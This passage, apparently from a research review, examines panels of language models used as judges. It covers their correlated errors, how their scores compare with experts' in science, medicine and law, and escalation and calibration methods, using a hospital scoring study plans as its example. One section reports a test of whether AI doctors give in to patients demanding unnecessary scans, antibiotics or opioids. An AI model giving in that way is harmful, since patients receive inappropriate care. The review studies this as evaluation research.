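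More sophisticated ways of combining the votes gained little. Weighting each model by its accuracy, which requires knowing some of the answers, raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The models' own accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were nearly equal. A method that estimates each model's error rates without an answer key raised accuracy on AlphaNLI by 0.8 percentage points but lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Weights that accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

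### How much the comparison proves

The best single model is hard to beat because Kohli identified it after seeing the answers. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI. A user who chose Claude for MNLI based on its SNLI results would have scored 68.3%, which is 3.7 points below the panel. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's vote also beat its average member. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital that doesn't know which model is best. A hospital with enough expert-scored plans could use half of them to choose a model and the other half to compare that model with the panel.

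The most common human label may also be just one of several defensible readings. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the label that counted as right. Across all 51, an average of 35% chose the panel's answer. When a label is doubtful, every model that disagrees with it is marked wrong, which inflates the correlation. But doubtful labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

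Kohli also asked whether the models made the same mistakes simply because some items were hard. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and independent voters on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer measure. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy may confuse every model. In Liu's account, difficulty for models produces all of the correlation. Kohli's study therefore shows that the models' errors coincide but not why, though the panel loses the same information whatever the cause.

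Groups of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the annotators' majority label counted as correct, even if most of them had made the same mistake.

A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as a laptop stand being silver. Each model used three different prompts, making 21 judges. Together they were worth only 2.6 effective votes, but their majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

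The panel's lead is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the comparison favours the panel. Scarinci and colleagues generated each description to fit a planned label and accepted that label without review whenever the majority agreed with it, which happened in 89% of cases. A single judge that disagreed with both the label and the majority was marked wrong even if it was right. From an audit of 400 such cases, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, or about 2.1% of the whole dataset. The panel's lead would disappear if the best judge had answered about three-quarters of the mislabelled cases correctly.

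Each of these tasks had a few fixed answers and involved no debate. Soundness scores for research plans could be more or less correlated than those answers, and discussion would make the agents' final scores less independent than their initial ones.

### Models from different companies

Using models from several companies is the most common way to make a panel diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

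After allowing for other similarities, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the second leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a panel of accurate models that fail on the same questions.

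The third dataset in the study is closer to rubric scoring. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The differences between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, which would limit any panel to about 1.5 effective votes. But the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, so any error in it appears in both differences. If people and models made equally large, independent errors, the correlation would be 0.5 even though the models shared no errors.

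Studies disagree about how much it matters whether models belong to the same family, or line of related models. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, analysed a 2025 competition in which six models from three companies scored computer-generated replies in debates. The correlation was 0.844 between the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.772 between those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Miyaguchi and Johnston conclude that the agreement partly reflects model family. In Kohli's study, however, the error correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

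Miyaguchi and Johnston correlated scores, while Kohli correlated errors. Scores agree partly because good judges recognise the same good work. Other results suggest that the largest difference in error correlation is between panels of copies of one model and panels of different models.

| Study | Same model, resampled or with another prompt | Different models in a family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
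| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | Not tested | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Not tested | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Using different models instead of copies of one therefore removes some shared errors, and choosing them from different companies removes a few more. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number was 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven, as expected from the finding about accurate models.

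The competition also shows how far a consensus can be from the human verdict. In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round, and the system that was supposed to oppose the user did too. The official annotators failed the system's reply on all four criteria, while all six models passed it on all four. On Quality, the criterion that covers truth and supporting evidence, each model matched the official verdicts less well than a baseline that passed every reply.

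Seven sets of scores from a much smaller Llama model correlated far less with the six models' scores, at 0.17 to 0.27. A low correlation doesn't make the small model a useful extra opinion, since random scores would also correlate weakly with everyone else's. Suppose two judges have an error correlation of 0.6, which makes them worth 1.25 effective votes. Adding a judge that guesses at random lowers the average correlation to 0.2 and raises the effective number to 2.14, even though the guesses add no information. The effective number is therefore useful only alongside the judges' accuracy.

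Model family also matters when a model wrote the work being scored. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers written by models from the same four families. To avoid mistaking good writing for favouritism, they kept the writer's family fixed and compared the judges. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the verdicts compared with a panel that represented all four equally. If a model helped write a research plan, it would make sense to keep models from its family off the panel or balance them with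 judges from other families.

### Roles, evidence and tools

Giving copies of one model different roles is cheaper than using different models, but a role may not change which mistakes a model makes. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% under six role prompts, including a strict one and a lenient one. The lenient role reduced the accuracy of the weaker Llama 3.1 8B by 10.2 percentage points, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers that were reasonable attempts. Neither result suggests that the role added a useful new perspective. But a model could make different mistakes under each role and still have the same accuracy, so a direct test would have to compare its errors across roles.

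Using different prompts also helps less than using different models. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Asking for more reasoning can make models' errors more alike. When Kohli told all nine models to reason step by step, their average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the majority's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

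Jev is a different kind of model from the three language models, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong scores from each of the seven graded sets. The three language models gave the same wrong score in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Human raters had disagreed about most of the items that several people scored, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable alternative scores.

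Agents that run on different models can still make the same mistake because they read the same evidence, and giving them different evidence addresses this problem. Condorcet's assumptions are more plausible for doctors who each run a separate test on a patient than for doctors who all read the same test result. For the sepsis plan, one agent could check the hospital's ward records for a valid comparison group, another could search for earlier trials of similar alerts, and a third could run code to test whether the study has enough patients. Each could still be wrong, but a misleading sentence in the plan would be less likely to mislead all three. The benefit would shrink if they all relied on the same incomplete database.

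*Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) uses a similar idea to evaluate computer interfaces, basing each simulated user's rating on its own documented evidence instead of a role description alone. The agents could also share their findings through discussion, although *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels usually improve judgement while debates often harm it. Kohli, Scarinci and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch all gave their judges the same material, so their results do not show how much separate evidence would help.

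The hospital could test this on plans its clinicians have already scored. It would run the panel once with shared evidence and once with separate evidence, then compare the accuracy and error correlation of the agents' first scores. When calculating the correlation for two agents, it should measure each agent's errors against a different clinician's scores. Otherwise, one clinician's mistake would look like an error both agents made.

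## Model consensus and expert judgement in science, medicine and law

Very few studies have compared debating models directly with specialists. In the studies of research proposals and medicine below, every model scored alone, and the researchers used one model's score, a vote among several models, or an average of their scores. The results are still relevant to debate because a debate starts from the models' separate scores.

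### Research proposals

*IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro* describe systems that write research proposals about artificial intelligence. Both papers use models to score the proposals and check those scores against expert ratings.

| | *IdeaScientist* | *InsightPro* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 |
| Proposals | 50 | 72 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of single models with experts | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three) | 0.43 to 0.59 (all five) |

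Both papers conclude that a good model agrees with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other. *IdeaScientist* bases this conclusion on an unequal comparison, the kind that the matched human baseline corrects. It compares each model with the average of the two experts, but compares the experts only with each other. If the experts' errors are independent, a third expert of the same ability would correlate with their average at about 0.63, slightly above the best model. A scorer that always gave the true quality would reach about 0.85, so noise in the experts' ratings explains only part of the models' shortfall.

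With only 50 proposals, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.37 to 0.75, so the best model may be as accurate as one expert or clearly worse. If the 0.59 in *InsightPro* is also a correlation with the experts' average, a fourth expert's correlation with that average would be about 0.67.

The models agreed with one another more closely than with the experts. In *IdeaScientist*, each of the five model judges correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four. By the same reasoning as before, two of these models would typically correlate with each other at about 0.63. The two experts correlated with each other at 0.56, and the best three models would correlate with a single expert at only 0.45 to 0.52. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the models share some standard that the experts do not.

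Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on in *InsightPro*, both for the experts and for every model. It was also the only one of six qualities on which GPT-6 Astra fell short of the agreement between experts. A possible reason is that added technical detail can raise a model's soundness score. In one of the paper's experiments, models scored short descriptions of ideas and then longer versions that kept the core idea but added technical detail. The single-agent system's average soundness score rose from 3.53 to 3.96 out of 5, while its contribution score hardly changed and its importance score fell slightly.

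*InsightPro* overstates its result when it concludes that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed a description is and have little to do with the quality of the idea. The longer versions also spelled out assumptions and drew on new evidence, which can make an argument sounder. Because the experts did not score both versions, the experiment cannot show whether models give more credit for detail than experts do. The result is still a reason for caution, since a sepsis plan with two extra pages on statistical methods might get a higher soundness score even if it still had no control wards.

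### Reports on finished experiments

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested GPT-5.5 on reports by an automated system that had developed ideas and run small experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5, working alone, agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). Two experts judging the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time.

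Both percentages measure agreement with one person, so this comparison is fairer than the one in *IdeaScientist*. GPT-5.5 was also close to the best possible result. The experts disagreed so often that even a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched only 72% to 78% of their judgements.

The experts agreed 58% of the time, and two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the experts could tell which report was better. GPT-5.5 chose the majority's favourite in eight of the ten pairs, and random choice would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

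The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to compare the initial ideas, before any experiments, and its results differed from human ratings. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave ideas from Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 4.03 for overall quality and ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.68. When GPT-5.5 judged originality, Gemini's ideas won 54.4% of their comparisons and Claude's won 48.9%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because originality differs from overall quality and the raters saw only ten ideas from each source. Still, the agreement on finished reports doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can judge untested ideas.

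### Facts in hospital summaries

Models have matched doctors more closely when they only had to look for particular facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked senior doctors to choose three facts that each of 30 hospital patients' discharge summaries must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten models then voted on whether machine-written summaries contained each fact. Seven physicians did the same for 60 summaries, two for each patient, and their majority vote was the expert reference.

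For summaries written with GPT-4o, the kappa between the models' vote and the physicians' vote was 0.81. When the researchers compared each physician with the other six, kappa averaged 0.67. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the models' kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the physicians' average for those summaries. The models' vote also did better than most of the ten models individually.

Grolleau and colleagues decided in advance that the models could replace a physician in this task if their kappa was no more than 0.10 below the physician's. The models met this standard on both sets of summaries, but only narrowly on the second, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.15. The results are good evidence that the models were about as reliable as one physician, but weaker evidence that they were better.

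The doctors had already done the hardest part by deciding which facts mattered. If they left a drug allergy off the list, a summary that omitted it could still get full marks. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the method alongside broader evaluations.

The models also checked for statements that contradicted the listed facts, and reported contradiction rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the system. In one case, they flagged a summary that described a switch from one blood thinner to another as if the patient were just starting treatment. The next doctor would not have known that the patient had already taken a blood thinner, or that there had been a reason to change it. A manual review supported the models on such cases, but the seven physicians voted only on whether facts were present, so the kappas do not measure how reliably the models find contradictions.

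### Clinical notes and medical answers

Bedi and colleagues had three models rate each of 56 texts for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averaged the ratings. Twenty clinicians each rated some of the same texts, with at least two clinicians per text. Overall agreement was 0.47 between the models and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, but it differed between two kinds of work.

| Agreement with clinicians | 31 clinical notes | 25 medical answers |
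|---|---|---|
| Three models, averaged | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Other clinicians | 0.46 | 0.52 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore are simple automatic measures that compare a text with a reference answer. On the notes, ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, matched the clinicians better than the three models did. On the answers, BERTScore did slightly better than the models. The models did better than both measures only when the notes and answers were combined.

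The samples are too small to establish any of these rankings. The models' 95% interval on the notes is 0 to 0.67, and the clinicians' is 0.20 to 0.95. Still, the figures show that a single average is a poor reason to trust the same models with both tasks.

### Comparing diagnoses

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. Three other models scored the same diagnosis separately, and the researchers averaged their scores. For 30 of the cases, a second human panel also scored the diagnosis.

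The three scoring models received only the diagnosis under test and the specialists' reference diagnosis, not the patient's records. The second panel also lacked the records but had access to the specialists' reasoning. The table shows how closely each group's scores matched those of the specialists.

| Quality | Models: Spearman | Second panel: Spearman | Models: weighted kappa | Second panel: weighted kappa |
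|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The models have a large lead in rank correlation but a much smaller one in kappa. Their scores averaged about one point lower than the specialists', which reduces kappa but does not affect rank correlation. The second panel's results are also uncertain, because a correlation of 0.40 on 30 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66.

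Bassett and colleagues corrected the difference in level by fitting a curve that converts each model's score into the score a specialist panel would typically give. The curve can have any shape as long as a higher original score never produces a lower corrected one. The correction removed the average gap, but it also reduced the spread between the best and worst scores from 29% to 13%, because no corrected score can exceed 5. The corrected scores are therefore better for judging how good a system is but worse for telling systems apart.

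A model that scores a diagnosis only by comparing it with a reference will repeat any mistake in the reference. The researchers sent more senior panels 20 cases in which most of the models strongly disagreed with the specialists, and showed them both sides' diagnoses. The researchers report evidence that the models' shared diagnoses were better than the first specialists'. If so, the scoring models had been giving low scores to correct diagnoses, and those scores would have counted as agreement with experts.

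### Conversations with patients

In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents talked to simulated patients, booked appointments and requested prescriptions. Several models then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using 102 criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. These models had more information than the scoring models in Johannesburg because they could read the patient's full record and check whether an agent had booked the appointment it mentioned.

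Between 79% and 93% of the models' scores were within one point of those given by licensed clinicians. The models agreed with the clinicians at least as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. Even so, the models could have been consistently stricter or more lenient than the clinicians, like the invented panel that scored all five study plans a point too low.

Vatanparvar and colleagues also used clinicians' annotations to refine the criteria, so the agreement might be lower with clinicians who had no part in that process.

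### The category that disappeared

A majority vote can overrule a correct minority judgement even when the models agree closely with doctors overall. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI doctors give in to simulated patients who demand unnecessary scans, antibiotics or opioids. Three models classified each of 1,425 conversations, and a majority vote decided whether the AI doctor had given in, refused appropriately, refused inappropriately or avoided the question. Two physicians classified 95 of the same conversations.

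The vote's kappa on whether the AI doctor gave in was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other, and the physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.94. But the vote never put a conversation in the "avoidance" category, which one physician used for five conversations and the other for ten. Instead, it classified 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 47 and 42 for the physicians.

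Gemini 2.5 Flash put seven conversations in the avoidance category. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast, never used it, so no conversation could get a majority for avoidance. Gemini's total falls between those of the two physicians, but this does not show that it chose the same conversations.

Peng and colleagues point out that this does not affect their main result, since an AI doctor that avoids the question has not given in. But it would matter to a patient who left without clear advice. Avoidance was so rare that losing the category completely barely changed the overall agreement, which is why a hospital should check each category separately.

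### Agreement among models in law and counterspeech

In law, one study of human-rights court material found that models agreed with one another more than the human raters did. That consistency would be useful if the models were applying a clear rule that people sometimes misapplied, but legal questions often have more than one defensible answer. Two lawyers can accept the facts of a case and still disagree about whether a restriction on someone's rights was proportionate. If every model gives the same answer to such a question, their agreement hides a dispute that a client would want to know about.

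There is little evidence that debate would help. When Bilgin and colleagues tested debate on yes-or-no questions about contracts, three copies of GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than one copy working alone. Those questions had known answers, so the result is only weak evidence about disputes over proportionality.

A study of counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or abusive messages, shows more directly that agreement between models does not make their scores valid. Agreement was 0.390 between models but only 0.107 between models and experts. The models' scoring overlapped somewhat on what makes a good reply, but had little to do with the experts' view. As with other shared biases, a larger panel or more discussion is unlikely to correct this.

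### Models judging their own work

A model may also give higher scores to work written by itself or by related models. *IdeaScientist* measures this self-preference while allowing for judges that score all work generously. If a judge scores proposals from its own family 8 points higher than other judges do, but scores all proposals 5 points higher on average, its excess self-preference is 3 points. The excess was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude 4.8, although Claude agreed slightly more with the other judges overall.

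Bassett and colleagues found no self-preference among their three scoring models, although all three had produced some of the diagnoses being scored. Each ranked GPT-5.1 first and itself lower. In Ansari and colleagues' study, however, all eight models favoured their own answers to physicians' questions. The results may differ because a reference diagnosis leaves less room for subjective judgement, but nobody has tested this by removing the reference.

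*InsightPro* cannot rule out self-preference in its comparison with experts. GPT-6 Astra, the model whose scores agreed most closely with the experts', had also generated all 72 ideas. If it had given every idea an extra point, its correlation with the experts would be the same.

Comparing models also cannot reveal a preference that they all share. If every judge overrates text written by models, none will stand out, but human work will still be at a disadvantage. The main comparison in *IdeaScientist* could not expose such a bias because all the proposals came from models. In Johannesburg, all three scoring models ranked the ward doctors' diagnoses below those of every AI system. The ward notes often lacked a structured list of alternative diagnoses, so part of that gap may come from how busy doctors write notes.

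### Where models track experts, and why

The table compares the main tasks. The coefficients measure different things, so each row is best read across rather than against the other rows.

| Task | Procedure | Models with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI doctor give in? (Peng and colleagues) | Vote of three | Kappa 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Is a listed fact in the summary? (Grolleau and colleagues) | Vote of ten | Kappa 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
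| How accurate is the diagnosis? (Bassett and colleagues) | Average of three | Spearman 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Which report is better? (Artiles and colleagues) | One model | 68% | 58% |
| How good is the proposal? (*IdeaScientist*) | One model | Pearson 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.56 |
| How good is the note or answer? (Bedi and colleagues) | Average of three | Intraclass correlation 0.47 | 0.43 |

Models came closest to experts when they had to decide whether something definite was in a text. The best evidence that this matters comes from Peng and colleagues, who had the same models and physicians judge the same conversations. The models' vote was nearly perfect on whether the AI doctor gave in but missed every case of avoidance. However, this was not a controlled comparison. Giving in was common and avoidance was rare, so the models may have missed avoidance because they used that category only as a last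 resort, rather than because it is hard to recognise.

Explicit rubrics are a less convincing explanation. Peng and colleagues defined avoidance in their instructions, but two of the three models never used the category. Vatanparvar and colleagues supplied 102 criteria, yet 7% to 21% of the models' scores were more than a point away from the clinicians'. The doctors in Grolleau's study wrote a list for each patient that specified exactly what the models should look for. A short list written for one case may help more than a long list written for every case, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same models both kinds of list and comparing the results with experts' judgements.

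The effect of missing context is also untested. The scoring models in Johannesburg tracked the specialists' ranking fairly well without the patients' records. Access to the records should still help a model judge a diagnosis, since it cannot tell that the reference is wrong without them. A proper test would have the same models score the same diagnoses with and without the records.

Experts may also apply unwritten standards. A clinical researcher who has seen several studies fail for lack of a control may give that flaw more weight than any rubric assigns it. *InsightPro* showed that models give higher soundness scores to longer versions of the same idea. It is not known whether experts are less impressed by the extra detail, so unwritten standards are a plausible but untested explanation for the disagreement over soundness.

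Differences in strictness are better understood. The correction by Bassett and colleagues, which they tested on cases held out when fitting the curve, can bring the models' average into line with the specialists'. It cannot fix a ranking that puts the wrong diagnosis first, and it does not explain why the models were stricter.

The conversations about unnecessary treatment would be a good direct test of debate. Gemini could quote the passage in which an AI doctor avoided the question, and the other two models could check it. They might accept the point, or Gemini might change its answer because it was outnumbered. The two physicians have already labelled 95 conversations, so researchers could have the models debate them and see whether the cases of avoidance reappear.

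## Combining panel scores with expert checks

A hospital that uses a panel can send plans the agents disagree about to a clinician, a step known as escalation. Clinicians still need to score a random sample of the plans the agents agree on, because the agents may all have made the same mistake. The hospital can also use this sample to measure how far the panel's average score is from the clinicians' and correct the panel's average.

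### Two agents with opposite starting positions

*Completing Missing Annotation* tests an escalation system called DREAM, which labels a passage relevant if it supports a known answer to a search query and irrelevant if it doesn't. Two agents, both running Llama 3.3 70B, start from opposite labels. Each criticises the opposing position, quotes evidence from the passage and gives a label. If the agents agree, DREAM accepts their label. If not, each reads the other's reasons and tries once more. If they still disagree, three crowd workers read the agents' last arguments and decide by majority vote.

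*Completing Missing Annotation* compares several methods on 700 query-passage pairs, using labels from seven graduate-level specialists in language processing. Only 212 of the passages were relevant, so the study uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant passages and on irrelevant ones. LARA, a rival method, escalates the cases where a single model is least confident.

| Method | Irrelevant passages | Relevant passages | Balanced accuracy | Escalated |
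|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA, few escalations | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA, many escalations | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Crowd workers alone | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |

The figures for DREAM and LARA exclude the cases they escalated, while the crowd workers labelled every case. When the crowd's decisions on escalated cases are included, DREAM still leads, with a balanced accuracy of 95.1%. However, with 700 pairs, a 1.3-point lead over the crowd workers could be due to chance.

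The debate record also helped the people who settled the escalated cases. Crowd workers reached a balanced accuracy of 92.0% with the record and 87.3% without it.

### How much the debate contributed

Exchanging reasons added about three points to balanced accuracy, so debate does not explain the gap between 73.9% and 95.2%. In the first round, each agent sees only the other's one-sentence starting position, so there are no arguments to answer. When the researchers stopped there and had another copy of the model settle the disagreements, balanced accuracy was 90.0%. A second round, in which the agents read each other's reasons, raised it to 93.3%, and a third left it at 93.2%. The agents might have gained some of those three points by reconsidering alone.

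The single model was also at a disadvantage. Its prompt told it not to explain its answer, whereas DREAM's agents had to quote evidence and give reasons. The researchers had also given the same prompt to three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to filter out obviously irrelevant passages, and had discarded any passage that all three rejected. The test pairs came from the remaining passages, so the test lacked many irrelevant passages that the single model would have labelled correctly. This helps to explain its 50.2%.

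The study has no control in which one model quotes evidence and explains its answer, and none in which two models do so without taking opposing positions, so its ablations can't separate the benefit of debate from the benefit of using two agents with a better prompt.

### When the agents agree on the wrong label

Two agents can agree on the same wrong label, which is a false consensus. About 5% of the labels that DREAM's agents agreed on in the first round were wrong, and longer debates brought no lasting improvement. The rate fell to 3.9% after the second round, a difference of about eight labels, and then rose again. The researchers think the second round corrects easy mistakes, while later rounds push the remaining ambiguous cases towards a wrong label of "irrelevant".

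DREAM's accuracy on each class implies that about 41 (6%) of the labels it accepted were wrong. It escalated only about 24 pairs to people, and most of the errors would have remained even if people had settled all of those pairs correctly.

The true error rate may be higher. In a separate check on the order of the starting positions, 269 of 676 agreed labels were "relevant", but the experts had found only 212 relevant passages among all 700. If both counts cover the same pairs, at least 57 of the agreed labels, or 8%, must be wrong.

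A low escalation rate doesn't mean the labels are accurate either. Two copies of Qwen 2.5 72B escalated only 2.6% of cases but had a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. Four Llama agents escalated 11.2% and reached 94.3%, slightly below the original pair, so the extra agents made more work for people without improving the labels.

False consensus is more common on hard questions. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models debated multiple-choice questions from professional fields. After debate, the models all agreed on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed.

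### Looking for disagreement before the debate

DREAM escalates the disagreements that remain after discussion, but discussion can remove disagreement without improving accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. At least one judge had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions before the debate, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

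About 80% of the rise in unanimity still occurred when the judges reconsidered without seeing any other verdicts, so reading the other judges' arguments contributed little. Shu concludes that any outside check should use the verdicts the judges give before reconsidering.

Shu dropped every program for which a judge's reply contained no readable verdict. These were mostly disputed programs, so the 291 that remained were easier than average. A hospital should therefore escalate a plan when an agent fails to return a score.

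First verdicts are still an incomplete guide to the panel's errors. The panel split four to three on 98 of the 600 programs. It was right on 65.3% of those and 85.5% of the rest. An expert who reviewed only the close votes would have seen about 34 of the panel's 107 errors.

Debate can still be useful after this sorting. *TRAE* (2026), which labels text on companies' environmental, social and governance records, sends uncertain items to an expert or has the agents debate them before a final judge decides. On those items, *TRAE* reports that debate matched expert labels more often than a majority vote did, though the final judge may account for some of the gain. For graded scores, a hospital also has to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement, as in Bousetouane's threshold.

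### Checking the unanimous scores

Escalation can miss errors that every agent makes. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two models matched merchants to database records, and 367 uncertain cases went to a review queue. Both models were wrong on only nine of these. In another 46 cases, both models wrongly reported that no record matched, but these labels were accepted, so a reviewer of the queue would not have seen them.

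Such errors are common because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. Using a very consistent model does not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was a worse guide to correctness for the most consistent of the leading models it tested.

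Expert clinicians therefore need to score a random sample of the unanimous plans without knowing that the panel agreed on them. If 5% of the unanimous scores are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. If the clinicians find three errors in 60, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. A sample of this size can expose a serious problem but is too small to establish that errors are rare.

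The agents' stated probabilities may also show doubt that does not appear in their votes. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the three models gave to each answer. They then used questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right answer's average probability reaches about 95% of the time. On a new question, the system keeps every answer that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the system acts on it, and otherwise it sends the question to a person. After the last round of debate, this rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 questions on which the models had agreed on a wrong answer, leaving about 106 undetected. Simpler cut-offs caught about as many errors but do not guarantee that the kept answers will include the right one at least 95% of the time.

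### A guarantee for accepted scores

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee about the judgements that a system accepts. Their models choose the better of two answers and abstain when they are unsure. The user sets an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the method looks for a confidence threshold λ such that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

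The method finds λ using a set of cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold, so that the model judges only the cases it is most confident about, and counts how often the model and the people disagree. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If that limit is no higher than α, the method tries a slightly looser threshold, and keeps the last one that passes.

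Suppose α is 10% and 200 cases are above a threshold. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper confidence limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. Using the upper limit reduces the risk of accepting a threshold only because the test cases happened to include few disagreements.

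Jung and colleagues used 500 human judgements to set the confidence thresholds for comparisons of chatbot answers. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed the pair to a stronger model when unsure. With a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the method's 90% guarantee. When GPT-4 judged all the pairs, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The system passes pairs only to stronger models, so a user who needs a verdict on the remaining pairs must still ask people.

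The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source, so it would not apply if the hospital calibrated on drug trials and then scored surgical studies. In a test on answers from systems that were absent from the calibration set, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but adding new systems is a fairly mild change.

The guarantee also applies only to average agreement across all accepted plans. If 80% of those plans are drug trials and the rest are surgical, the panel can agree with the clinicians on 97.5% of the drug trials but only 60% of the surgical plans and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who supplied the judgements, and they may be wrong.

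Later methods extend the idea. *SCOPE* (2026) accounts for the order in which a model receives two answers, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to the joint vote of several judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases a second way before abstaining, but leaves graded and subjective work to future research.

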